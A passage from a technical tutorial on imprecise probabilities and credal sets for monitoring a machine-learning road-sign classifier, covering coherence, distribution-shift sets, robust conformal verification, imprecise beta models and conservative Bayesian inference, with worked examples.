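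A person's prices avoid sure loss if no combination of the bets they accept is certain to lose money. Suppose the engineer takes an upper probability of 0.03 from the camera's supplier and a lower probability of 0.05 from an accident study. Someone betting on these numbers would sell the ticket for 0.03 and buy it back for 0.05, losing 0.02 whatever the classifier does. No distribution satisfies both bounds, so the credal set is empty.

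Sure losses can be harder to spot. Course slides from NC State (2022) take an example from *Introduction to Imprecise Probabilities*, a 2014 textbook edited by Thomas Augustin and colleagues. Someone draws a ball from an urn. One bet pays 10 if the ball is green, 5 if red and nothing if black. Another pays nothing for green, 5 for red and 9 for black. A person willing to pay 5 for the first bet and 6 for the second will pay 11 for the pair, which returns at most 10. Lowering the second price to 4 removes the sure loss.

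Coherence is a stricter requirement than avoiding sure loss. Suppose the engineer would pay up to 0.90 for a ticket on a correct reading but would not sell a ticket on a misreading for less than 0.12. These prices cannot lead to a sure loss, but they are incoherent. Buying the first ticket for 0.90 gains 0.10 if the classifier is right and loses 0.90 if it is wrong, and selling the second ticket for 0.10 has the same result. An engineer who accepts the first trade should therefore accept the second, so the upper probability of a misreading should be no higher than 0.10.

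In general, lower expectations are coherent if, for any bets *f*₀, *f*₁, ..., *f*ₙ and any whole number *m* ≥ 0,

max over outcomes ω of { Σᵢ [*f*ᵢ(ω) − *L*(*f*ᵢ)] − *m*[*f*₀(ω) − *L*(*f*₀)] } ≥ 0,

where the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *n*. The sum is the gain from buying *f*₁ to *f*ₙ at their lower prices. When *m* is zero, the condition only rules out a sure loss. When *m* is positive and the condition fails, *m* purchases of *f*₀ at its stated price would always turn out better than a package the person already accepts. They should therefore be willing to pay more for *f*₀ than they have stated.

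By the envelope theorem, lower expectations are coherent in this betting sense exactly when they are the minimum expectations over some set of distributions. An engineer who computes the bounds from a non-empty credal set therefore gets coherence automatically, while one who collects separate bounds from suppliers, tests and experts has to check that they are coherent.

Coherence also extends a few stated bounds to other quantities. In Miranda's example, a person who prices the two bets on the urn at 5 and 4 should be willing to pay at least 2.8 for a third, which returns 2 for green, 3 for red and 4 for black. The least favorable distribution that fits the first two prices has 20% green balls and 80% red, and under it the third bet is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.8. Miranda and other researchers call this step natural extension, and the calculation with the repair records was another example.

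### Betting commitments or one unknown distribution

There are two ways to read the interval from 0.01 to 0.08. On the betting reading, an agent is committed to buying the ticket at any price below 0.01 and selling it at any price above 0.08. There need not be a correct probability in between. Levi thought that an agent could assess the evidence clearly and still conclude that any exact number would be arbitrary. On the second reading, one distribution in the set is correct, but the engineer doesn't know which. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis because it shows how much the answer changes from one candidate distribution to another. Miranda points out that both readings lead to the same bounds, at least before conditioning on new evidence.

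Monitoring requires the sensitivity interpretation. The fleet has some actual mixture of lenses, and the upper value is useful if it is at least as high as the failure rate that this mixture produces. Labels can test whether it is. If the classifier misread 20 of 100 randomly chosen signs, the engineer would have strong evidence against every distribution in the set, since even the worst predicts about eight. Coherence does not guarantee that the upper value is high enough. Buying at 0.01 and selling at 0.08 is coherent even if the true rate is 0.20, and the agent would then lose money on average by selling tickets at 0.09.

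The true distribution changes as grease builds up and garages replace lenses, but the upper value remains valid as long as the current mixture belongs to the set. This assumption is weaker than the exchangeability behind the conformal thresholds, but it still needs justification.

### Confidence intervals, belief functions and probability boxes

If the classifier misread 30 of 1,000 signs through greasy lenses, a 95% confidence interval for that failure rate runs from about 0.02 to 0.04. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples from greasy lenses. The 95% does not measure how many lenses in the fleet have scratches.

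A belief function assigns probability to groups of outcomes without dividing it within each group. If a garage recorded 60% of lenses as clean and 40% as "greasy or scratched", the failure probability would be between 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.018 and 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.038. Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, derived bounds of this kind and a separate rule for combining sources of information. Every belief function gives the lower probabilities of some credal set, but some credal sets have lower probabilities that no belief function gives. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, argues that belief functions are too narrow for some common types of uncertainty.

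A probability box sets lower and upper bounds on a cumulative distribution function at every value. For example, it bounds the probability that the classifier first recognizes a sign at 50 meters or less, and does the same for every other distance. A probability box is usually easier to compute with than a general credal set, but it can include distributions that the engineer has reason to exclude.

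### One prior or many

A precise Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty with a single probability distribution, would have the engineer put a prior on the shares of clean, greasy and scratched lenses. The failure probability for the next sign depends on this prior only through the average shares. Any prior that treats the three conditions alike has average shares of one-third each, so it gives a failure probability of 0.04, which is below the cost threshold.

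A Bayesian can express uncertainty about the shares by putting a prior over them. If that prior is uniform over all possible combinations of shares, there is a 26% probability that the fleet's failure rate is above 0.05, and the monitor can report that too. A poorly supported probability also changes faster with new evidence. For a car whose lens is equally likely to be in any of the three conditions, a single misreading raises the probability of misreading the next sign from 0.04 to 0.062. If the engineer knew that the car's failure rate was exactly 0.04, the probability would stay at 0.04 after a misreading. So a single prior can distinguish ignorance from knowledge, even though both give 0.04 for the first sign.

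Defenders of credal sets reply that equal weights aren't neutral, because they depend on how the engineer divides up the conditions. Suppose the test report had listed scratches from grit, ice scrapers and car washes separately, each with a failure rate of 0.08. Equal weights on the five conditions would give (0.01 + 0.03 + 3 × 0.08)/5 = 0.056, and the monitor would raise the alarm even though nothing about the cars had changed. The interval is from 0.01 to 0.08 under either list. The philosopher Mark Kaplan accuses orthodox Bayesians of false precision, because they make people name a number even when they have no reason for choosing it. A prior over the distributions doesn't avoid this charge if the monitor averages over it, since the result is still a single number that depends on the chosen weights.

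A famous argument for using sets of distributions is less helpful for monitoring than it looks. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue". The first preference implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the opposite, so no single distribution fits both. Lower probabilities fit both because they are 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, but 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue". However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Katie Steele's observation that this defense of the preferences works only if the person's beliefs are truly indeterminate. In monitoring, one distribution in the set is right but unknown, and no distribution in the set supports both preferences.

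Adam Elga's objection to imprecise probabilities uses two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. If the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet lies between −10 and 15. Someone who judges each bet by its worst case will turn down both and miss the certain gain of 5 from accepting both. Philosophers disagree about whether a good decision rule has to forbid turning down both.

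A similar mistake is possible in a monitoring system. Suppose one camera misreads 8% of signs at night and 1% by day, while a second misreads 1% at night and 8% by day. Adding the two upper probabilities gives 0.16 expected misreadings per sign, but the true expected total is 0.09 at any hour. Computing the upper expectation of the total directly avoids the error, because the upper expectation of a sum can be smaller than the sum of the upper expectations.

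The more serious difficulty for credal sets is deciding what belongs in them. If the engineer adds a cracked lens with a failure rate of 0.30, the upper probability rises from 0.08 to 0.30, even if only one car in 10,000 has such a lens. Giving the cracked lens a prior weight of 0.0001 would raise the average by less than 0.00003. Critics also ask why a set should have sharp boundaries if the evidence is too vague for a sharp probability. A set of sets would face the same objection, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies pragmatically that a model should be only as complicated as its use requires.

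For the fleet, that suggests restricting the shares of lens conditions as far as the records allow, and no further. The 30% limit on scratched lenses did this without requiring an exact share for any condition. If garages had inspected a random sample of 1,000 lenses, the engineer would have good grounds for particular shares, and averaging over them would cause fewer unnecessary alarms than assuming the worst case.

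## How large a set to allow for distribution shift

In the lens example, the engineer could list every possible condition in advance. Usually the engineer can't, and instead has data from one distribution, expects deployment to differ from it, and has to decide how large a difference to allow for. The common approach is to define a set of distributions around the known one and choose the set's size. In the examples below, the road-sign classifier misreads *p* = 1% of signs under the training distribution, and the cost threshold is again *t* = 0.05.

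### Sets around one distribution

A simple option, which goes back to the statistician Peter Huber in 1964, assumes that a share 1 − *e* of the deployment images come from the training distribution and the rest come from a distribution about which the engineer knows nothing. Statisticians call this contamination. In the worst case the classifier misreads every image from the unknown source, so

*U*(failure) = (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*.

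With *e* = 0.03, the upper probability is 0.97 × 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.0397, and the monitor does not raise an alarm. With *e* = 0.05, the upper probability is 0.0595, and it does. The alarm starts at about *e* = 0.04. If *e* is above 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm however well the classifier did in testing, because *e* alone exceeds the 0.05 threshold.

A second option is to assume that no kind of image is more than *r* times as common in deployment as in training. The share of misread images can then grow from *p* to at most *rp*, so the upper probability is *rp*, capped at 1. With *r* = 10, the upper probability is 0.10, which triggers an alarm. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) describes this set as the result of deleting part of the training distribution. A ratio of 10 means that deployment could consist of any tenth of the training data, including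 the tenth with the most failures.

The two sets cover different shifts. Suppose 3% of deployment images show snow, which the training data lack. Contamination with *e* = 0.03 covers this shift, but no ratio bound does, because snow's frequency has risen from zero. Now suppose 2% of the training images show night scenes and the fleet starts driving only at night. A ratio bound of 50 covers this shift, but contamination would need *e* = 1, because no daytime images remain.

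Divergence balls contain every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. An *f*-divergence measures the distance between a deployment distribution *Q* and a training distribution *P* as the average of *f*(d*Q*/d*P*) under *P*, where d*Q*/d*P* is the density ratio and *f* is a convex function with *f*(1) = 0. Choosing *f*(*z*) = ½|*z* − 1| gives the total variation distance. A total variation ball of radius *e* contains the contamination set of the same size, and its upper failure probability is *p* + *e*, capped at 1. Choosing *f*(*z*) = *z* log *z* gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which the upper probability is the largest *q* satisfying

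*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)] ≤ radius.

| Set | Size | Upper failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | *e* = 0.03 | 0.0397 |
| Contamination | *e* = 0.05 | 0.0595 |
| Density ratio | *r* = 10 | 0.10 |
| Total variation ball | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Kullback–Leibler ball | 0.05 | 0.055 |

A Wasserstein ball accounts for how far the images have to change, and its radius limits the average change per image. Suppose an image's haze has a strength between 0 and 1, and every sign the classifier reads correctly would need 0.2 more haze before the classifier misread it. A radius of 0.006 then allows 0.006/0.2 = 3% of the images to become misread, and the upper probability is 0.04. If many signs are already close to being unreadable, the same radius allows more of them to become misread. A Wasserstein ball suits gradual changes such as a lens getting dirtier, but the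 engineer has to choose a measure of distance that reflects what makes signs hard to read. Some change detectors also use Wasserstein sets. The related Lévy–Prokhorov ball lets every value move a little and a small share of them move anywhere. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses it to cover local and global changes together.

Sometimes the engineer has bounds for each input but doesn't know how the inputs depend on each other. If 2% of images have glare, 3% have blur, and the classifier fails exactly when both occur, the failure probability is 0.0006 under independence but could be anywhere from 0 to 0.02 otherwise. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) carry such bounds through a neural network layer by layer in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*. The resulting lower and upper probabilities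 hold for every input distribution that fits the stated bounds.

### Combining several training domains

An engineer with data from several sources can use them to determine the set. In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) assume that each training set comes from its own distribution, fit a distribution to each, and form the set from all weighted averages of the fitted distributions. The lens example used the same method. Caprio and colleagues also allow for contamination of each distribution, to cover conditions unlike any of the sources. With *e* = 0.03 for all three lenses, the upper failure probability, which comes from the scratched lens, rises from 0.08 to 0.97 × 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.1076.

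The theory aims to bound a learned model's expected loss when the data distribution can be any member of the set. If a component is trained on data from one member and operates under another, the bound grows by the set's diameter, which is the largest total variation distance between two members. A large diameter can make the bound useless. For example, a simple program can tell day images from night images almost perfectly, so a set containing both distributions has a diameter close to 1, and an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. Measuring the failure rate separately by day and by night and taking the higher value gives a far tighter bound.

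Caprio and colleagues suggest several ways of constructing the set, one of which has a serious flaw. It gives each observed outcome a lower probability equal to its smallest nonzero frequency in any training set. In their example, one training set contains three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and another contains six 5s and two 6s. The lower probability of a 4 is 1/3, which excludes the frequencies of the second training set, where 4 never occurs. Numbers that appear in neither set get an upper probability of zero, so a monitor using this method would treat snow as impossible if no training set included it.

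The theory also assumes that the deployment distribution belongs to the set. Caprio and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and leave it to future work to guarantee that it holds.

### Robust conformal verification

The conformal thresholds described earlier require the new data to be exchangeable with the calibration data. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that the deployment distribution lies in an *f*-divergence ball around the calibration distribution. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements over time, such as "stay above 60 feet for the next 105 steps". Each run of a system has a margin, which is positive if the run meets the requirement. The monitor predicts the margin, subtracts an allowance for prediction error, and raises an alarm if the result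 is not positive.

To set the allowance, the engineer sorts the prediction errors from *K* calibration runs and takes a quantile. Ordinary conformal prediction uses the level (1 + 1/*K*)(1 − δ), where δ is the tolerated probability that the error exceeds the allowance. For a total variation ball of radius ε, the robust version uses the level (1 + 1/*K*)(1 − δ + ε). The higher level is needed because a shift within the ball can move up to a share ε of the errors from below the allowance to above it.

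Their running example is a simulated F-16 fighter. They added random noise to the altitude of one flight path, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 for testing. A neural network used the first 100 steps to predict the next five. With δ = 0.2, ε = 0.142 and 2,000 calibration runs, the allowance rises from the 1,601st smallest error to the 1,885th. They repeated the experiment 50 times with 100 test runs each, and only the robust allowance achieved the intended 80% coverage, meaning the true margin was at or above the monitor's lower bound in 80% of runs.

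Coverage of 80% (δ = 0.2) is a weak guarantee against missed alarms. A run can violate the requirement without raising an alarm only if the prediction error exceeds the allowance, so the probability that a run is a missed violation is at most δ. But if only 2% of runs violate the requirement, a monitor that never raises an alarm also satisfies δ = 0.2. At that violation rate, δ has to be 0.01 or less to guarantee that the monitor catches at least half of the violations.

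A small δ limits the size of the ball, because the quantile level reaches 1 when ε = δ, and from that point on no finite allowance works. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, report the same limit for a method that predicts which states a system can reach. The guarantee of catching half of the violations would therefore hold only for shifts smaller than 0.01, and the F-16 shift was 14 times that. The method also needs more calibration runs as ε approaches δ. With δ = 0.05, it needs 19 if there is no shift, 99 for ε = 0.04 and 999 for ε = 0.049.

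Shifts that look minor can have a large total variation distance. In a second study, a simulated robot arm picked up a box and carried it past a person. For testing, Zhao and colleagues moved the range of starting positions by 1 centimeter along each of two axes, from 40–60 to 41–61 centimeters. The two ranges overlap by 95% on each axis, so the distance between the distributions of starting positions is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. If ten independent quantities had each shifted by 5% of their range, the distance would be 0.40, twice the tolerated δ of 0.2. The method needs only the distance between the distributions of prediction errors, which was smaller, at an estimated 0.051. Computing a quantity from a run can reduce an *f*-divergence, such as total variation distance, but never increase it.

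However, Zhao and colleagues estimated the 0.051 from 800 runs under each of the two conditions, including the predictor's errors under the new condition. An engineer with 800 such runs from the new condition could use them to set an ordinary conformal threshold and would not need a ball. Zhao and colleagues used the estimate only to validate the method, and they suggest treating the radius as a tuning parameter in practice. In a follow-up on drone swarms, *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) created the shift by lowering the drones' reference speed from 6 to 5.9, and they also note that the radius is often not known beforehand.

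The method is now also used in control and planning. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a negative worst-case margin triggers a safety override, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses robust conformal bounds for safe planning.

In the race-car experiments by Lin and colleagues, the robust version did worse than ordinary conformal prediction both when laser readings were missing and under strong noise, where it detected 63% of dangerous approaches, against 90% for the ordinary version. The radius was 0.08 because that was the largest value their calibration data supported for δ = 0.1. They had about 61 validation runs, and a radius of 0.09 would have needed 99. The amount of data therefore determined the radius, regardless of the actual shift. But this can't explain the lower detection rates, because with the same calibration errors, a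 higher quantile never makes the allowance smaller and so can only add alarms. The drop must have another cause, perhaps the random selection of calibration data, since the results varied widely between trials. These figures are therefore poor evidence against using larger sets.

### Imprecise neural networks

*Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* (Dutta, Caprio and colleagues, 2024) constructs the set by exploring the system before deployment. The goal is to bound how well a controlled robot performs when its starting state can come from many distributions. Three small neural networks predict performance from the starting state, and the lowest and highest predictions form an interval. A verification tool searches for the starting state where this interval is widest. The researchers then simulate 200 runs near that state, retrain the networks and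 repeat the process 20 times.

Their set is a mixture of uniform distributions over the explored regions, contaminated by an arbitrary distribution of starting states. They prove that the interval, with a safety margin added at both ends, contains the true performance with probability at least 95% for every distribution in the set. The proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a worst-case loss over the whole set. Training on a finite number of simulated runs can't ensure that, so the experiments are needed to check whether the interval is reliable in practice.

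They tested the method on ten simulated robots, from a pendulum to a humanoid, with starting states drawn uniformly from the whole space. Ordinary conformal prediction fell below 95% coverage on six, with a low of 91%. The imprecise networks reached 99% or 100% on all ten. Robust conformal prediction with a radius of 0.02 also reached at least 95% on all ten, usually with narrower intervals.

| Robot | Interval width, robust conformal (radius 0.02) | Interval width, imprecise networks |
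|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Walker | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Ant | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| Swimmer | 0.0036 | 0.05 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.0012 | 0.042 |

The imprecise networks had narrower intervals on three robots, including the humanoid, and wider ones on seven. The inverted pendulum's interval was 35 times as wide. Dutta and colleagues' method does not require an estimate of the shift in advance, which they argue is an advantage. But the uniform test distribution belongs to their set by construction, so the experiment shows that the method works inside the set, not whether it works outside it. Worn joints or a slippery floor would change how the robot moves from a given starting state, and exploring more starting states in the original simulator would not reveal this change.

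### Bulk-calibrated sets

Contamination makes the worst-case expected loss infinite when the loss has no upper limit, because the worst case is (1 − *e*) times the average loss plus *e* times the largest possible loss. This is a problem for quantities such as repair costs or braking distances, but not for a failure probability, which can't exceed 1.

Chen and colleagues confine the contamination to a "bulk" region that contains most of the training distribution. They use held-out data to ensure, at a chosen confidence level, that the region is large enough. With 1,000 held-out points and 95% confidence, the method can certify coverage of at most 95.7% of the training distribution. A separate term covers losses outside the region, but it depends on quantities that can't be determined from the training data. A snow scene unlike anything in training could easily fall outside the region, so the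 method controls the worst case best for conditions that resemble the training data.

They used these sets to train models, so their results concern prediction errors, not alarms. In one test, they trained a linear model on house prices in the eastern half of California and tested it on the westernmost fifth. Its average error was $107,000, compared with $123,000 for a method based on Wasserstein sets and $127,000 for ordinary training. Over the worst 2% of predictions, the averages were $239,000, $265,000 and $277,000, respectively.

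In another test, Chen and colleagues trained models to classify online comments and measured accuracy separately for 16 groups, defined by the identity a comment mentioned and its correct label. Adding contamination to an existing worst-group method raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 51.6% and average accuracy from 77.0% to 82.8%. Ordinary training had the highest average accuracy, 89.1%, but was right on only 2.2% of comments in its worst group. Random guessing would get about half of every group right, so 51.6% is barely better than chance. The researchers deliberately used a simple model to compare training methods.

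Their third test, on simulated stock ordering, shows that too large a set can hurt performance. When 10% or 20% of the test data came from sudden surges in demand, contamination sets gave the best trade-off between the average cost and its variability. Without surges, sets with a large *e* were too cautious and did worse than some alternatives.

### Choosing the size

All these guarantees fail if the deployment distribution lies outside the set. Suppose the engineer chooses *e* = 0.03, but 10% of the images come from new conditions and the classifier misclassifies all of them. The true failure rate is then 0.109, while the monitor's upper value is still 0.0397, so it raises no alarm. More training data won't prevent this, because the same data could precede a small shift, a large one or none at all. Chen and colleagues write that the contamination level is "not identifiable from training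 data alone", so the engineer needs other information to choose *e*.

Expert judgement is one source for the size, and it works best when the size has a meaning that people can assess. Contamination is the easiest case because *e* is the share of unfamiliar conditions. If it snows on 11 days a year and the training data contain no snow, *e* = 0.03 is a reasonable value for the year as a whole. Hardly anyone could say whether a Kullback–Leibler radius should be 0.05 or 0.5. But the right value depends on the time scale. On one of those 11 days, almost every image may show snow, and a set sized for the whole year then gives no protection. If an expert also knows that the classifier misreads at most half of the signs in snow, rather than possibly all of them, the upper failure rate for the year falls from 0.0397 to 0.0247.

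Using past shifts to choose the size of the set takes less guesswork. Suppose the company has launched the classifier in 19 cities, and the highest failure rate was 0.04. If the next city is exchangeable with those 19, the chance that its rate will be higher than all of theirs is at most 1 in 20. Setting *e* = 0.03 gives an upper value of about 0.04, which matches this record. With only four earlier cities, the chance of exceeding the highest rate could be 1 in 5. Exchangeability is a strong assumption, since companies tend to start in easy places. In the housing test, Chen and colleagues imitated past shifts by holding out blocks of the eastern region in turn and choosing the settings that worked best across them. These settings also did well in the west, which is encouraging but only one example.

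Unlabelled deployment data come from the conditions the monitor actually faces. The engineer can train a program to distinguish old images from new ones. If it is right 60% of the time on an equal mix of unseen images, the total variation distance is at least 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, apart from sampling error. This bound can show that a set is too small but not that it is large enough, because a better program might find a bigger difference. Like any test on inputs alone, this one can't detect concept shift. The difference may also be harmless. If it comes from new roadside advertisements, a ball of radius 0.2 gives an upper failure probability of 0.21 and causes a false alarm.

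Out-of-distribution detectors offer a more useful figure, the share of images that come from new conditions. In the earlier wildlife example, this share was 20% and the estimated failure rate was 0.21. Without labelled images from the new cameras, the engineer can use the 20% as *e*. The failure rate on familiar cameras was 0.09, so the upper value is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 = 0.272. This is about 0.06 above the earlier estimate, a small increase for a component this unreliable, and the engineer doesn't have to guess how well it performs in the new conditions. For the road-sign classifier, the same 20% would put the upper value at 0.208, more than four times the cost threshold. This would raise the alarm even if the classifier read every new image correctly, and only labels from deployment could show that the alarm was unnecessary.

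## Updating the set on operating evidence

So far the engineer has fixed the set before deployment. Once the classifier is on the road, evidence comes in about particular images, such as how blurred they are, and about the failure rate, if someone checks the classifier's outputs against the actual signs. Bayes' rule updates a single distribution on such evidence, and the simplest way to update a credal set is to apply it to every distribution in the set.

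### The generalised Bayes rule

This procedure is called the generalised Bayes rule. If *A* is a misreading and *E* is the evidence, the new bounds are

*L*(*A*|*E*) = min *p*(*A* and *E*)/*p*(*E*), *U*(*A*|*E*) = max *p*(*A* and *E*)/*p*(*E*),

taken over all distributions *p* in the set. Every distribution has to give the evidence a positive probability.

Suppose the probability that the classifier misreads the present sign is between 0.001 and 0.05. A blur detector flags 50% of the images that the classifier misreads and 5% of those it reads correctly, so a flag multiplies the odds of a misreading by the likelihood ratio of 10. At the lower end, the odds rise from 0.001 to 0.010, a probability of about 0.010. At the upper end, they rise from 0.053 to 0.526, a probability of 0.345. The upper probability was at the cost threshold of 0.05 before the flag and is now far above it.

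The flag is useful evidence, but it has made the interval about seven times as wide. If the detector doesn't flag the image, the odds are multiplied by 0.50/0.95, and the upper value falls to 0.027.

The numerator and denominator of the fraction have to come from the same distribution. The upper probability of a flagged misreading is 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025, and the lower probability of a flag is about 0.0505. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.496, which is too high because the numerator uses a failure rate of 0.05 and the denominator uses a rate of 0.001.

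Robust Bayesian analysis uses the same calculation to measure how much a conclusion depends on the prior. If all reasonable priors lead to nearly the same answer, the choice between them doesn't matter. After the flag, the answers 0.010 and 0.345 are on opposite sides of the cost threshold, so the choice of prior determines whether there is an alarm. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, distinguish robust analysis, which measures the gap between the two answers, from conservative assessment, which tests whether the worst answer is still acceptable.

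### Learning a failure rate from checked images

Suppose the classifier starts work in a new city, and someone checks its outputs on a random sample of *n* images and finds *k* misreadings. A precise Bayesian would give the unknown failure rate a beta prior (a standard choice for proportions) with mean *m* and strength *s*. The expected failure rate after the check is (*k* + *sm*)/(*n* + *s*), so the prior counts for as much as *s* extra images of which the classifier misread a share *m*.

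Walley's imprecise beta model fixes *s* but allows every *m* between 0 and 1. The expected failure rate then has the bounds

*L* = *k*/(*n* + *s*), *U* = (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*).

The lower value treats all *s* extra images as correct readings, and the upper value treats them all as misreadings. The difference between the two values is *s*/(*n* + *s*), which starts at 1 and falls to half after *s* observations (Bernard, *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, 2006). These are the results for *s* = 2.

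| Images checked | Misreadings | Observed frequency | Upper value | Alarm at *t* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.091 | yes |
| 39 | 0 | 0 | 0.049 | no |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.020 | no |
| 39 | 1 | 0.026 | 0.073 | yes |
| 59 | 1 | 0.017 | 0.049 | no |

The observed failure frequency is 0 after either 20 or 100 correct readings, so a monitor that used it would treat both records alike. The upper value is lower for the longer record, and it first falls below 0.05 at the 39th correct reading. Each misreading increases the number of images needed by 20. With a single uniform prior (*s* = 2, *m* = 0.5), the expected failure rate would already be 0.045 after 20 correct readings, so the monitor would not raise an alarm.

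Thirty-nine images are still weak evidence. A classifier with a true failure rate of 0.05 would read all of them correctly 14% of the time, and it would take 59 images to bring this probability below 5%. The upper value is the highest expected failure rate over the set of priors. It does not bound the true rate at any particular confidence level.

The result also depends on *s*, for which Bernard suggests 1 or 2. With *s* = 1, the upper value falls below 0.05 after 20 correct readings, rather than the 39 needed with *s* = 2, so the choice determines whether the next 19 images set off alarms.

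One argument for setting *s* to at least 1 is that standard statistical tests disagree with each other. In Bernard's example, a process has produced eight successes and two failures, and the question is whether its success rate is above one half. The *p*-value ranges from 0.011 to 0.055, depending on whether the tester planned to stop after ten trials, the eighth success or the second failure, and on whether the calculation counts results exactly as extreme as the observed one. The imprecise beta model with *s* = 1 gives exactly these two numbers as its lower and upper probabilities that the success rate is at most one half. A smaller *s* would give a narrower range that excludes some of these *p*-values.

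The imprecise Dirichlet model, which Walley introduced in 1996, does the same for more than two outcomes. In Walley's example, marbles are drawn from a bag of unknown colors. After draws of blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, the probability that the next marble is red is between 1/8 and 3/8 for *s* = 2. A uniform prior gives 2/9 if three colors are listed as possible and 2/16 if ten are. The model's interval is the same for any list, so it avoids the problem that arose when the test report divided scratched lenses into three kinds. An engineer who counts several kinds of misreading can split or merge some of them without changing the intervals for the rest.

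### Sets that never learn

Before any checks, the imprecise beta model's interval for the probability of failure on the next image runs from 0 to 1. The interval can still narrow because *s* limits the weight of each prior relative to the data. Without a limit on *s*, the set would include priors that put all their probability on a failure rate of 0.999, 0.9999, and so on. No run of correct readings can change such a prior, so the upper value would stay at 1.

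The lens example has this defect. Suppose one car has misread 10 of its last 100 signs, a record about 1.5 million times as probable with a scratched lens as with a clean one. But the credal set allowed any probabilities for the three lens conditions, including a probability of 1 for a clean lens. Bayes' rule leaves that probability at 1, so the car's probability of misreading the next sign is still between 0.01 and 0.08.

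The usual reply is to exclude such extreme priors. If each lens condition has a prior probability of at least 1%, the same record raises the lower value from 0.01 to 0.061, which is above the cost threshold. The assumption is modest, but the engineer has to justify it, because evidence cannot narrow the bounds when the set includes every prior.

Wrong labels can also stop the imprecise beta model from learning. With perfect labels, a single correct reading rules out a failure rate of 1. But if the person checking an image has a 1% chance of recording a misreading as correct, a failure rate of 1 remains possible after any number of apparently correct readings. The model's set includes priors that put almost all their weight arbitrarily close to 1, so the upper value never falls. Limiting the prior mean *m* to at most 0.9, for example, would let the model learn again.

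### Conservative Bayesian inference

Safety engineers can rarely justify a complete prior for a failure rate, but they may be able to justify part of one. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) starts from such a partial prior and finds the least favorable posterior result among all the complete priors that fit it. Researchers developed it for software such as nuclear protection systems. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, extended it to records that include failures and applied it to self-driving cars. (The lead author, Xingyu Zhao, is not the Zhao of the robust conformal work.)

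Their example uses the fatality rate of human drivers in the United States in 2013, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The developer's goal is a car 100 times as safe. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this goal, and certain that hardware failures such as burst tires keep its fatality rate at or above 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. The question is how many miles without a fatality would make the assessor 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

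Write *g* for the goal, *b* for the human rate and θ for the prior confidence in the goal. The worst prior has only two points. It puts the probability θ on the rate *g*, because among the rates that meet the goal, this one makes a clean record least probable. It puts the rest just above *b*, because among the unacceptable rates, this one makes a clean record most probable. After *n* miles without a fatality, the confidence that the rate is at most *b* is therefore at least

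θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

The same formula works for the road-sign classifier. Suppose the goal is a failure rate of 0.01, and the engineer wants to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.05.

| Method | Miles without a fatality | Signs without a misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test | 275 million | 59 |
| CBI, 90% prior confidence in the goal | 69 million | 19 |
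| CBI, 10% prior confidence in the goal | 476 million | 125 |

CBI can require less testing than the classical method, but the reduction comes entirely from the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They acknowledge that justifying such strong beliefs for cars is still an unsolved problem. The partial prior also contains no information about failure rates below the goal, so even a billion correctly read signs would not support a claim that the classifier's failure rate is below 0.005.

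Failures make the results much more sensitive to the partial prior. After one fatality, it takes 3.9 billion miles to support a bound of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion miles under a uniform prior. The worst prior now places the 90% on the lowest allowed rate, 10⁻¹⁵, where a fatality is least probable. The required mileage is approximately

*n* = [log(*b*/10⁻¹⁵) + log(19/9)] / *b*,

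where *b* is the new bound. If the assessor raised the lowest allowed rate to 10⁻¹², the requirement would drop to 2.2 billion miles. If it were zero, no mileage would be enough. A number that hardly matters before the first fatality therefore matters a great deal afterwards.

### Different questions have different worst cases

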